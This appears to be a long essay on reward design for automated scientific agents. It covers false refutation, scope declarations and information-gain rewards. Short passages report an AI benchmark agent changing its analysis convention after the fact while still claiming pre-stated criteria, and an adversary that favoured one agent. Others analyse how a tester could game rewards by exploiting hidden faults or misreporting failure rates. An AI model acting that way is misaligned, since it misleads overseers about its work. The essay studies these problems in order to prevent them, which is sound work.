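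Competition between proposers might therefore protect variety in a laboratory too. In the earlier calculation, with a false-refutation rate of 20% per test, the bold hypothesis earned 0.32 points on average and the timid one 0.72. If three proposers proposed the same timid hypothesis and shared the credit, each would earn only 0.24, and the bold hypothesis would become the better choice. At a false-refutation rate of 35%, fifteen proposers would have to share the timid hypothesis before the bold one became the better choice, so competition is unlikely to make up for a very harsh tester.

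Some people respond to rejection by giving up. *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) describes a larger online game with two reward structures. In one, three institutions offered equal prizes. In the other, the first institution offered one large prize, the second two medium ones and the third four small ones. With unequal prizes, players who fell behind in earnings were more likely to quit, even though they had produced high-quality work. Boudreau and colleagues cite an older estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. An automated proposer can't quit, but a laboratory might cut the proposer's budget after repeated failures.

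### Do scientists play safe?

Reviewers can dislike novelty without making scientists avoid it. A scientist might submit a bold proposal anyway, or win a grant with a safe one and spend part of the money on something riskier. To show that scientists avoid novelty, a study needs evidence about what they choose to work on.

*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations and the Potential Benefit* (2026) argues that researchers have an incentive to conform to what reviewers expect. Researchers can adopt safe working assumptions, which are likely to lead to publishable papers, or riskier ones, which might lead to a breakthrough but usually won't. If reviewers prefer papers that share their own assumptions, conforming becomes a sensible career choice. This argument is similar to the calculation for bold and timid hypotheses, and neither measures what scientists actually do.

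In 2021, Fast Grants, a fund for Covid research, asked scientists it had supported how they would work if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. About 78% said they would change their research "a lot", which suggests that many scientists fit their work to what funders will support. But the question was hypothetical, the respondents had sought an unusual kind of grant, and a change of topic doesn't always make research bolder.

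In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long-term funding and tolerates early failures, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced more papers that were highly cited, but also more that did worse than any of their earlier work. This pattern is what you would expect from people taking greater risks.

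The institute also chooses its scientists carefully and funds them generously, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from tolerating failure. But the result is consistent with the strike calculation, in which a bold hypothesis does much better when the arbiter waits for a third failure before rejecting it. Overall, the evidence that reviewers mark down risky work is stronger than the evidence that scientists respond by avoiding it.

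### Limiting what reviewers can demand

Ploegh proposed three reforms. Reviewers would estimate the cost and effort of every experiment they requested. Expert editors would check whether each experiment could affect the conclusions and be done without undue delay. Reviewers would give a simple yes or no on the paper. Estimating the cost would make reviewers consider it, although they still wouldn't pay it. The editor's check is more important because it makes someone responsible for refusing bad requests.

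The journal eLife, which three research funders launched in 2012, adopted rules with a similar purpose. Its reviewers discussed their reports with one another and the editor before the journal made a decision. The editor then sent the authors a single letter listing the essential changes, instead of passing on every reviewer's demands. The journal generally asked for new experiments only if the authors could finish them in about two months.

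When the pandemic closed laboratories in 2020, eLife told its editors to accept papers that could stand without more data, even if extra experiments would have made them stronger. If the data supported only part of a claim, authors could limit the claim or state that it needed further evidence. In 2023, the journal stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review. It now publishes the papers it sends for review as reviewed preprints, with the reviews and an editorial assessment, so a reviewer's criticism can't block publication.

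It is hard to tell how much each rule helped, because the journal introduced several together and authors who disliked long revisions had a reason to submit there. The two-month limit could also turn some demands into rejections, since a reviewer who wanted a six-month experiment could argue that the paper wasn't ready.

Discussion between reviewers might even make them harsher. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favorable ones. But discussing a specific request is different from seeing a score, because one reviewer can explain why an experiment another reviewer asked for is unnecessary. A laboratory that lets critics confer should probably have them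 discuss their reasons before they see each other's verdicts.

Registered reports go further than eLife's rules, because reviewers approve the experiment before anyone knows the result.

### What restrains human reviewers

Journals seldom pay reviewers, and practically never pay them per rejection. Many scientists review out of duty or curiosity, or because they want the editor to think well of them, but they can still be harsh. In 2009, the biologist Virginia Walbot asked whether universities were training students to be "pit bulls" by teaching them to tear published papers apart. An editorial in BMC Biology, *Pit-bull reviewing, the pursuit of perfection and the victims of success*, took up the complaint two years later. Ploegh also thought that some reviewers asked for experiments mainly to show that they could be critical. A refutation reward would add a direct incentive for harsh criticism,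 which people already overdo without being rewarded for it.

Human reviewers also have reputations. They may be anonymous to the author, but the editor knows who they are and can stop consulting someone who makes foolish demands. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* (2011) describes a game in which players solved test problems and reviewed one another's solutions. Players cooperated more when they knew who had reviewed their work, and those who cooperated reviewed more accurately. Unlike a tester that never proposes anything, most reviewers are also authors and will face similar demands themselves.

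Training could make a tester exploit its incentives more thoroughly than a person would, because the tester gets a score after each of possibly many thousands of attempts. A scientist reviews a limited number of papers and may never learn which objections changed the editor's mind.

Authors can also try another journal. Several journals rejected George Akerlof's paper on markets in which sellers know more than buyers, but he eventually published it and later won a Nobel Prize for that and other work. In 2015, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero examined 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of these, 12 of them before any reviewer saw them. Still, papers that reviewers scored lower tended to receive fewer citations.

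If each journal independently rejected 70% of the sound papers it received, about 17% of sound papers would still be unpublished after being submitted to five journals. A laboratory whose only tester wrongly rejected 70% of sound hypotheses would lose that 70% unless a different tester rechecked them.

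## Can a hypothesis state its limits and stay testable?

The reviewer can ask for a mouse experiment, and the tester can pick a calcium-rich broth, because nobody wrote down in advance what the hypothesis about K covers. In a scope declaration, the proposer states, before seeing any test, which organisms the hypothesis is about, the conditions and range of values over which it should hold, how large the effect should be and how to measure it. A test outside the declared scope then can't refute the hypothesis.

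### A declaration for compound K

| Part | What the proposer declares |
|---|---|
| Population | The five strains of B in the laboratory's collection |
| Conditions | Any of four listed broths, all low in calcium, at 36.5 to 37.5 °C |
| Range | 5, 7.5 or 10 mg of K per litre, used within two weeks of being made |
| Effect | Growth at least 20% slower than without K, for every strain, broth and dose |
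| Measurement | Cloudiness of the broth over eight hours, on a reader calibrated that day |
| Mechanism, claimed separately | K blocks an enzyme that B needs |

Suppose the tester grows strain 3 in a listed broth at 37 °C, with 5 mg of K per litre and many flasks, and shows that growth slows by less than 20%. This test is within the scope, so it refutes the hypothesis, even if strain 3 is the one the proposer cared about least.

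If the tester uses a calcium-rich broth and K fails, the result goes on record but refutes nothing.

A test on the boundary is harder to judge. Suppose the tester sets the incubator to 37.5 °C and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.3 °C, so the flasks may have been at 37.8 °C. The arbiter should call this test inconclusive whether K passes or fails. If passes counted and failures didn't, the proposer would want every test done at the boundary. *EvoBelief* applies a similar rule to its agents. If nobody observed the condition a hypothesis requires, the test counts neither for nor against the hypothesis.

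Finally, suppose the tester mixes K with the purified enzyme in a tube, and the enzyme keeps working. This result counts against the proposed mechanism, but it can't refute a claim about growth because nothing grew in the tube. King similarly notes that a negative result may refute one component of a hypothesis and leave the rest viable. If the mechanism was the main reason to expect K to work, the growth claim is now less likely, and the laboratory should probably test it again within the claim's scope.

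### Declarations in psychology

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that researchers state in every empirical paper which people, materials and procedures the findings should apply to, and why. One of their examples is a study in which bridge players overestimated how well they would score. In the sample statement for that study, Simons and colleagues expect the same result in other games of skill where people regularly face the same opponents, but warn that it may hold only for games that also involve luck. They also specify what a faithful replication would need, such as players who meet at least weekly.

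The comment *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) explains why researchers must state the limits of a finding before anyone tries to replicate it. People interpret differences in procedure flexibly, so it is often impossible to settle afterwards whether a replication was faithful to the original. A blog post, *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, complains more bluntly that authors suddenly remember the limits of their findings when someone fails to replicate them.

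No declaration can list every limit. Simons and his colleagues ask researchers to state the limits that evidence, theory or expert opinion suggests, then say that they know of no others. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, says in its glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that anything not listed is assumed not to matter. A laboratory that adopted this default would take a hypothesis to hold under any condition its proposer had not excluded. The result in calcium-rich broth would then have refuted the original hypothesis about K, which gives a proposer a good reason to think about limits early.

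Simons and his colleagues don't require researchers to state limits that almost any reader would find obvious, such as that a listening experiment requires people who can hear. A proposer could use this exemption as a loophole by claiming that a limit it forgot to state was also obvious, so the laboratory would need a list of standard conditions for each type of experiment.

The idea has gained some support. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology publishes *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, and *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* recommends such a section in place of the usual paragraph on limitations. Neither shows that writing one changes what researchers claim.

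Evidence from medicine is discouraging. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that 335 articles, or 62.9% of its sample, mentioned limits on how far their results generalised, but 52.2% of those made generalised claims anyway. By the published counts, the rate was about 56% among articles that mentioned no limits, and the review found no evidence of an association between mentioning limits and making generalised claims. Most of the stated limits were presumably ordinary limitations paragraphs, and a structured statement might do better. But a stated limit is unlikely to restrain anyone if ignoring it has no consequences. In a laboratory, the arbiter should hold the tester to the declared scope, and also the proposer when it summarises its findings.

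### Barring monsters

The main objection to scope declarations is that a proposer can keep shrinking the scope until nothing could refute the claim. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, described this happening in mathematics. He used an argument in an imaginary classroom to retell the history of a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler had noticed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always seemed to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

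One pupil offers a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the total is 4. Another pupil, Delta, answers that this isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two. Two pyramids joined along an edge then give 3, and a picture frame gives 0. Delta changes the definition each time to exclude the new shape, a method the teacher calls monster-barring. An exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as a solid for which the formula holds, which would end the dispute but make the formula empty. "K works in every suitable broth" would be empty in the same way if "suitable" turned out to mean a broth in which K works.

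Delta has a point about the other pupils' motives. He borrows a complaint from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that people had once invented new functions for practical purposes but now invented them to find fault with their predecessors' reasoning. A tester rewarded for refutations does much the same. But the picture frame is a counterexample to the formula regardless of why a pupil produced it, unless someone had excluded frames beforehand.

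A pupil called Beta accepts the exceptions and restricts the formula instead. In the instalment after *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, he excludes solids with hollows, then those with tunnels, but misses an exception each time. He then restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. The teacher objects that this may leave out many solids that fit the formula, and that it doesn't guarantee that every convex polyhedron fits.

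The teacher prefers to take the limit from the proof, which begins by cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat, as if it were rubber. A picture frame can't be flattened this way, so the teacher claims the formula only for solids that can. This limit is also incomplete, because a small cube standing on a larger one can be flattened but has a total of 3. The ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube breaks a later step of the proof, so the teacher adds a second condition.

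Narrowing a claim can therefore lead to a discovery. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the solids that fit the formula proved worth treating as a class, because they are the ones that can be deformed into a sphere without tearing.

### How a useless compound keeps a perfect record

The declaration for K covers five strains, four broths and three doses, or 60 combinations. Suppose K does nothing, and the laboratory tests each combination once and counts a significant slowing as a pass. Each test then has a 5% chance of passing. If the proposer may drop every combination in which K fails, an average of three will remain, with a 95% chance that at least one does. The narrowed hypothesis will then have passed every test within its scope.

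Retesting the survivors with new flasks reduces the chance that any remain to about 14%, and another round reduces it to less than 1%. Using new data each time is important. When a counterexample turns up, EvoBelief narrows the rule to whatever its surviving evidence supports, then checks whether that evidence is still enough. In most of its simulated worlds, the evidence is enough if it includes successes with at least two different objects in two separate episodes. That standard is reasonable where the same action always has the same effect, but three lucky combinations could easily meet it. In its discussion of limitations, EvoBelief acknowledges that random effects would call for statistical tests instead of counts.

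### Rules against shrinking

The simplest rule is to lock the hypothesis's stated limits before testing, just as the tester's criterion is locked. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, shows why an agent's own account isn't enough. In one run, the results exceeded an earlier cap on variance. The agent changed a convention in its analysis and still described all its criteria as stated in advance.

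A proposer can get around the lock by submitting 60 hypotheses, one for each combination, and about three will survive even if K is useless. The laboratory should therefore make hypotheses from the same batch share one error budget. A proposer can also declare something vague, such as "healthy cultures", and decide later which cultures were healthy.

Locking also helps a hostile tester. If K works in 59 of 60 combinations, the tester can refute a claim about all 60 by testing the one where K fails. That refutation is correct, but a record that says only "refuted" leaves out the 59 combinations where K worked. The proposer could instead claim that K slows growth by at least 20% on average across the 60, provided that someone other than the tester draws the combinations at random. However, K could meet that claim while doing nothing in 12 combinations, if it slowed growth by 25% in the other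 48.

Rewarding breadth gives the proposer a reason not to narrow a hypothesis too far. Suppose a hypothesis that survives testing earns one point for each combination it covers, and it survives only if it is true in all of them. If it already covers n combinations, adding another raises the expected score when the chance that K works there, given that it works in the others, is more than n/(n + 1). With nine combinations covered, the proposer should add a tenth if that chance is above 90%. The proposer can exploit this rule by adding near-duplicates, such as a sixth strain that differs from the fifth by one harmless mutation. Someone else should list the combinations and group close relatives together, although nobody can be sure beforehand which differences matter to K.

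The laboratory can also treat a narrowed hypothesis as a new one. If K fails in one of the four broths, the original is refuted, and the proposer may register a version that covers 45 combinations. This version is worth less, and it gets no credit from the tests that suggested the new limit. A proposer might respond by always starting with an absurdly broad claim and narrowing it after each refutation, so the laboratory should penalize the proposer for each refuted version.

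Testers can abuse this rule by reporting failures one at a time. A tester that knows K fails in three broths can then be rewarded for three refutations instead of one. Rewarding only the first refutation would stop this, but the tester would then have no reason to test the narrowed versions properly.

Lakatos's teacher suggests a further rule, that every new limit needs a reason that doesn't come from the failed test. For K, the reason might again be that calcium binds it, leaving less of it free to reach the enzyme. The limit then becomes "at least 5 mg of free K per litre". This is better than "not in calcium-rich broth" because it also covers anything else that binds K and implies that a larger dose should work even with calcium present.

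A language model can invent a plausible reason for almost any limit, so the arbiter should require each reason to make a new prediction that succeeds, as Lakatos demanded. Applied strictly, this rule would reject some real limits, since a laboratory may find that K fails on strain 4 and not learn why for years. The arbiter could accept an unexplained limit that holds up in new flasks, but reward the narrowed hypothesis less.

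### Mapping where a hypothesis stops holding

Growing B at 45 °C is unfair only if someone uses the result to refute the hypothesis. The same experiment can help show where K stops working. If K works at 37 °C and fails at 45 °C, the laboratory can try 41 °C, then halve the remaining gap twice more. Three reliable tests would find the limit to within one degree, as long as the effect fades steadily with temperature. If K works at 41 °C, the proposer can register a broader hypothesis and test it on new flasks.

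Tests outside a hypothesis's stated scope can also expose a bad explanation that tests inside it would miss. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI scientists that defend general claims against their own data, describes three agents whose measure passed validation on new data at a distance of 10 metres, although it encoded the wrong physics. The paper recommends checking whether an agent's reasoning still works under different conditions.

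Newtonian mechanics is a well-known example of a theory with known limits. Its formula for momentum is accurate to within 1% up to about 14% of the speed of light, but at 90% of that speed the true momentum is more than twice what the formula gives. Engineers still use the theory for bridges and cars because they know the speeds involved are well within the range where it is accurate.

Newton could not have said in 1687 that his mechanics holds only at speeds well below that of light, because nobody had any reason to suspect it. He recommended stating a conclusion generally and adding exceptions if they turned up, a rule that Beta quotes and rejects. If a theory with no stated limits is taken to apply everywhere, then fast electrons refuted Newton's mechanics as he stated it. But a laboratory that discarded the theory for that reason would lose something extremely useful. Restricting the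 theory to low speeds wouldn't have covered every failure, since Mercury moves at less than 0.02% of the speed of light and still strays from the orbit the theory predicts.

EvoBelief avoids undeclared limits by restricting each rule to the cases its evidence covers. If an agent learns that heating decomposes one compound, it may not apply the rule to other compounds until it has evidence from them. This restriction is sensible for an agent about to heat something, but it would have been a bad one for Newton's theory of gravity. Edmond Halley used the theory to predict the return of a comet that travels far beyond Saturn, then the most distant known planet, where nobody had tested the theory.

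A laboratory can record both the scope the proposer claims and the scope the evidence supports. For example, the proposer could claim that K works on all five strains, and the tester could try to refute that, while the laboratory relied on K only for the strains it had already tested.

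## What could a tester be paid for instead of refutations?

Locked criteria, error budgets and scope declarations restrain the tester, but it still gains whenever a hypothesis fails. A laboratory could also reward the tester for something else. One obvious option, which statisticians have worked on for decades, is to value a test by how much information it is expected to provide.

### Measuring information in bits

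In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) built such a measure from Claude Shannon's work on communication. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. If a hypothesis has probability p of being true, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. Entropy is 1 bit when the hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, 0.47 bits when it is 90% likely to be true, and zero once the answer is certain.

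The fair test from the earlier examples fails 5% of true hypotheses and 80% of false ones. At even odds, the calculation goes like this:

1. Before the test, the entropy is 1 bit.
2. The hypothesis fails with probability 42.5%. Its chance of being true is then 5.9%, and the entropy is 0.32 bits.
3. It passes with probability 57.5%. Its chance of being true is then 82.6%, and the entropy is 0.67 bits.
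4. The average entropy afterwards is 0.425 × 0.32 + 0.575 × 0.67 = 0.52 bits, so the expected gain is 0.48 bits.

An unfair test might fail 95% of true hypotheses and 99% of false ones. A failure would then lower the chance that the hypothesis is true only from 50% to 49%, and the test's expected gain would be 0.011 bits. A test that every hypothesis fails has an expected gain of zero, because its result shouldn't change anyone's beliefs.

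The two rewards rank these tests in opposite orders, however good the proposer is:

| Chance that the hypothesis is true | Refutations per fair test | Refutations per unfair test | Bits per fair test | Bits per unfair test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.725 | 0.986 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.425 | 0.970 | 0.48 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.125 | 0.954 | 0.21 | 0.003 |

The laboratory should set the tester's reward before it knows the result. Suppose a hypothesis is 90% likely to be true and fails the fair test. Its chance of being true drops to 36%, so its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. If the tester's reward were the actual reduction in entropy, it would lose almost half a bit for finding a very important result.

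*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that the expected gain also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far beliefs move. If the laboratory paid for the actual movement, a failure would earn 1.24 bits in this example and a pass only 0.07. A tester that knew of a hidden fault would then have an incentive to use it against promising hypotheses. If the laboratory instead pays the expected 0.21 bits for completing the experiment, whatever the result, the tester has no stake in whether the hypothesis fails.

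Information gain doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, though. At even odds, a test that fails 20% of true hypotheses and 95% of false ones also yields 0.48 bits, but it fails four times as many true hypotheses as the fair test. Lindley intended his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. A laboratory that drops a hypothesis after one failure is making a decision, so it needs a separate limit on false refutations.

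### Cheap tests

Statisticians usually set aside the cost of an experiment when they compare designs, as Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*. A laboratory can't ignore the cost. It could subtract the cost from the value of the information or divide the information by the cost.

Suppose the fair test costs £100, the unfair one costs £2, and the laboratory values a bit of information at £500. Net of cost, the fair test is worth about £140 and the unfair one about £3.40. But the fair test yields 0.48 bits per £100 spent and the unfair one 0.54, so a tester paid according to bits per pound would choose the unfair test.

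The harm depends on how the laboratory treats a failure. If it rejects a hypothesis after one failure, it will reject 95% of its true hypotheses. If the arbiter weighs each failure by Wald's method, a failure in the unfair test multiplies the score against the hypothesis by only 1.04. It would take 73 failures in a row to reject it, so the main risk is that the laboratory wastes time.

The ratio also overstates the combined value of the cheap tests. Fifty of them cost the same as one fair test but yield about 0.41 bits in total, even if their errors are independent, because later results partly repeat what earlier ones showed. They yield less if they all use the same faulty reader.

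Something similar happens with K. Suppose K is equally likely to slow growth by 25% or to do nothing. An experiment with three flasks in each group yields 0.33 bits of information, and one with twelve yields 0.83. The smaller experiment yields more bits per flask (0.055 against 0.034). If the laboratory instead subtracts the cost of the flasks, expressed in bits, the larger experiment scores higher whenever a flask costs less than about 0.028 bits.

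It is probably better to reward a tester for the information a test yields minus its cost than for the ratio of the two, though someone must then decide how much a bit of information is worth. If a laboratory prefers the ratio because its budget is fixed, it should compare whole programmes of tests, so that the tester can't gain by splitting one good experiment into many poor ones.

### Who supplies the probabilities?

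All these figures depend on the failure rates and on the prior, which is the probability that the hypothesis is true before the test. If the tester supplies them, it can make an unfair test look excellent. For example, if it claimed that its test fails only 5% of true hypotheses when the actual rate is 95%, the expected gain would rise from 0.011 to 0.82 bits. The arbiter would then believe that a failed hypothesis had less than a 5% chance of being true.

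The prior should also come from someone other than the tester, but the arbiter's prejudices can then affect which hypotheses get tested. If the arbiter gives an unusual hypothesis a 1% chance, the fair test yields only 0.019 bits. A tester rewarded for information would skip that hypothesis and test more conventional ones, which might discourage the proposer from suggesting unusual hypotheses even though none had been refuted. The laboratory could reserve some tests for hypotheses that the arbiter considers unlikely.

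An honest tester can also overestimate how informative a test is because it doesn't know about a fault. Suppose the density reader has a 40% chance of being broken, and a broken reader makes every hypothesis fail. The test that was fair with a working reader then yields 0.17 bits instead of 0.48. If the calculation ignores the chance that the reader is broken, the tester gets credit for almost three times as much information as the test provides.

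If the arbiter does include the reader, the tester gains by checking that the reader works. Testing the hypothesis only when it does yields 0.29 bits on average, so the check adds 0.12 bits. But the check by itself reveals nothing about K, so a tester rewarded for each step's information separately would get nothing for it and would probably skip it. Rainforth and colleagues point out that choosing the most informative next experiment is generally worse than planning for the information from the whole series, so the laboratory should reward the tester for the whole series.

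Rainforth and colleagues describe cases in which an adaptive procedure keeps choosing similar experiments because its model of the experiment is wrong and can't represent that possibility. If the model assumes a straight-line relationship, for example, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. A tester using such a model for K would test only no K or the maximum dose, and would never find out that K works best at a moderate dose. This can happen without any dishonesty, and Rainforth and colleagues say that researchers have found few practical ways to prevent it.

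### Information about the wrong thing

A tester can also gain bits by answering questions nobody asked. Suppose a flask contains one of 16 equally likely strains of bacteria. Sequencing the bacteria would identify the strain and yield 4 bits, while an experiment on whether K works can yield at most 1. If the laboratory rewards any reduction in uncertainty, the tester will sequence bacteria instead of testing K.

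The usual solution is to choose the quantity of interest beforehand. Everything else that affects the result, including the strain and the state of the reader, becomes a nuisance parameter. The calculation accounts for these parameters, but the tester is rewarded for learning about them only if that helps determine the quantity of interest.

Choosing the quantity can still be hard. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) distinguishes between information about a model's parameters and information about future observations. An experiment might measure very precisely how tightly K binds to an enzyme but barely improve predictions of how fast B will grow. If the laboratory wants to use K in broth, it should reward the tester for improving the growth predictions.

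### The cost of the calculation

For tests with two possible results, the calculation takes a few lines. It is much harder if a result can be any number, or if the hypothesis is a complicated simulation. The basic method simulates many possible results, then runs a second set of simulations for each one to estimate its probability. For most problems, reducing the method's average squared error by a factor of 100 takes at least 1,000 times as much computation.

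With a limited number of simulations, the basic method also tends to overestimate how much information a design would provide. A tester that searches thousands of designs for the highest estimate will tend to find designs with inflated estimates. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods that remove this bias, so the arbiter should use one to recalculate the winning design's estimate before rewarding the tester.

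Researchers have already used expected information gain to train programs that choose experiments, sometimes through reinforcement learning. According to Rainforth and colleagues, these programs choose faster and produce better designs than earlier methods. But they learn in a simulation based on a model specified in advance, whereas a discovery agent often has to propose the model as well as choose the experiments.

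This has been difficult for language models. In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated worlds based on real scientific models, including the spread of a disease, the growth of sea mammals called dugongs, and people's choices between money now and money later. Because they wrote the simulations, they could calculate the expected information gain of any experiment an agent chose.

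All six models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled both to design experiments and to work out the rules of the worlds. Letting an agent write statistical models of its data and use them to plan the next experiment didn't reliably help.

These models are old, and current ones would presumably do better. Gandhi and colleagues also used information gain only to grade the agents, so their results don't show what a language model would do if it were trained on that score. *ATLAS* uses a related idea that doesn't require knowing the true model: it picks the experiment on which its candidate models disagree most. An experiment on which they all agree can't help choose between them, but if none of them is true, it might show that they are all wrong.

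### Paying for a gap between two agents

PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, suggests a reward for testers that doesn't need a prior. They stopped their maze builder from making impossible mazes by adding a second solver. The builder's reward is the second solver's best score over several attempts minus the first solver's average score. This difference estimates the first solver's regret, or how much better it could have done. If quicker solutions score higher, the builder gets the largest reward for the easiest maze that the first solver can't yet solve, so the difficulty should rise gradually as the first solver improves.

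Besides the labyrinth, Dennis and colleagues tested the solvers on another unfamiliar maze designed by a person. Solvers trained with PAIRED solved it in 18% of trials. Solvers trained on random mazes, or against a builder rewarded only for making them fail, never solved it. In the experiment with a simulated hopping robot, the adversary rewarded for regret kept the task feasible even after the researchers removed the limit on its strength.

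Later researchers found that the method often works less well than its theory predicts. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) had an adversary build websites, and agents trained with the original PAIRED failed to learn. One reason was that the two agents had very similar scores early in training, so the adversary got almost no signal. The researchers used whichever agent did better as the reference, and rewarded the adversary for building simpler sites until the agents began to succeed. Agents trained this way completed more than 80% of the easiest test tasks.

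*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite problem in a car-racing game. One driver fell behind early, and the adversary settled on simple tracks that the other driver could manage but the weaker one still couldn't complete after five million training steps. In mazes, the researchers improved PAIRED by encouraging all three agents to explore more and having the weaker solver imitate the stronger one. This raised the average success rate on twelve test mazes from 24% to 59%, but a method that selects useful mazes from randomly generated ones reached 64% without training an adversary.

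The theory also has a gap. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) built a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some rounds the agent can see which lever is correct, and in the others it has to guess. The guessing rounds have high regret because a player who knew the answer would do much better, but the agent can't learn anything from them. Training concentrated on those rounds, and the agent then failed even when it could see the answer. Beukman and colleagues designed the game to cause this problem and say it has seldom mattered in earlier benchmarks.

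In the case most relevant to a laboratory, an adversary favoured one agent over another. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a robot, with an adversary that could change the resistance of the robot's joints during a run. The adversary seemed to work out which of the two agents it was facing. It applied stronger forces to one and made the task easier for the other, so the gap between them grew and training didn't work. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart, but the agents may have started to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was controlling it.

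### Rival hypotheses

To use regret in science, a laboratory could substitute a rival hypothesis for the second solver. The tester would earn credit for K's failure only if the rival passed the same test. The tester would then gain nothing from running a ten-year trial that counts every hypothesis as failed until the trial is over, or from demanding proof that no claim could satisfy.

It would still reward the tester for using a broken density reader. If the reader gives the same number for every flask, the result matches the prediction of the rival hypothesis that K does nothing, so the rival would pass and the tester would get credit. A wall in a maze is different because it stops both solvers. Since nearly every hypothesis has a rival that predicts no effect, many of the worst tests would still be rewarded.

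The laboratory can fix this by comparing K with the positive control, the antibiotic that slows B by about 25%. The tester gains a point if the antibiotic passes and K fails, and loses a point if K passes and the antibiotic fails. Suppose the antibiotic fails each test as often as a true hypothesis does, and K is as likely to be true as false. In the fair test, the antibiotic passes 95% of the time and K passes 57.5% of the time, so the tester earns 0.375 points on average. In the unfair test, the antibiotic passes 5% of the time and K passes 3% of the time, so the tester earns 0.02 points on average.

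This reward doesn't require a prior or a list of failure rates, but the tester still earns it only by finding false hypotheses. A tester that is fairly sure K works has little reason to test it, even if the laboratory needs the confirmation. A reward for information covers both confirmation and refutation.

Problems similar to PAIRED's also arise in the laboratory. Two rival hypotheses that make almost the same predictions will pass and fail together, so the tester gets no reward for comparing them. If the arbiter can choose among many rivals after seeing the result, one will probably match even pure noise, so the laboratory should name the rival before the test.

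Favouritism is harder to prevent. If the tester knows which flasks contain K, it can handle them badly, so someone else should label the flasks with codes. Codes won't help if the tester picks a calcium-rich broth that disables K but doesn't affect the antibiotic. The reference still passes and the reader still works, so only K's declared scope can show whether the failure counts.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

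A laboratory could also ask the tester to state, before each experiment, the probability that the hypothesis will fail, and reward it for the accuracy of these forecasts. The Brier score, long used to judge weather forecasts, penalizes each forecast by the square of its error, so the tester does best by reporting the probability it believes. For example, if K has a 30% chance of failing, a forecast of 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an average penalty of 0.57.

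Rewarding a tester for accurate forecasts works if someone else chooses the tests. A tester that chooses its own can pick one that every hypothesis fails, forecast failure with certainty, and get a perfect score every time.

Scoring the tester against a simple baseline removes part of this incentive. Gandhi and colleagues scored their agents' predictions against a baseline that always predicts the average result, so an agent gains nothing from a prediction that does no better than the average. In a laboratory, the arbiter's own forecast could serve as the baseline. If the arbiter also knows that the test is impossible to pass, the tester gains nothing by predicting failure.

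But the tester now benefits from faults that only it knows about. If the reader is broken and the arbiter expects a 42.5% chance of failure, the arbiter's penalty is 0.33 and the tester's is zero. The laboratory can at least use the tester's forecast. When a tester is almost certain that a hypothesis will fail and the arbiter isn't, the arbiter should find out why before the experiment starts.

Forecasts could also help check the failure rates used in the information calculation. The tester would predict how often its test fails a compound that works, and the laboratory would try the test on the antibiotic. The unfair test fails a working compound 95% of the time, so a tester that claimed 5% would raise its average Brier penalty from about 0.05 to 0.86.

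This deters large lies better than small ones. If the tester claims the rate is 90%, the extra penalty is only 0.0025, but the apparent information gain nearly triples, from 0.011 to 0.032 bits. The laboratory should therefore calculate the tester's reward from failure rates it has measured itself, and use the tester's forecasts mainly to decide which tests need a closer look.

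## How can one measure whether a tester is too harsh?

Trying a test on the antibiotic shows how often that test fails a compound that works. It doesn't show how the tester behaves when it picks its own tests, and a tester can refute a true hypothesis by running too many of them, stopping early or choosing an unusual broth. To find out how often this happens, the laboratory can use planted hypotheses, or plants, which look like the proposer's own but whose truth or falsity it already knows:

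1. Collect some hypotheses that are true and some that are false. If the antibiotic slows B by 25%, the laboratory can relabel it "compound M". "M slows growth by at least 20%" is then true, and "M slows growth by at least 40%" is false.
2. Mix them in among the proposer's hypotheses, with the same wording and format, and keep the answers where the tester can't read them.
3. Let the tester choose, run and interpret its tests as usual, and let the arbiter rule as usual.
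4. Record how often the tester refutes the planted truths and, separately, how often it refutes the planted falsehoods.
5. Adjust the tester's reward or the amount of evidence that the arbiter demands, then repeat with new plants.

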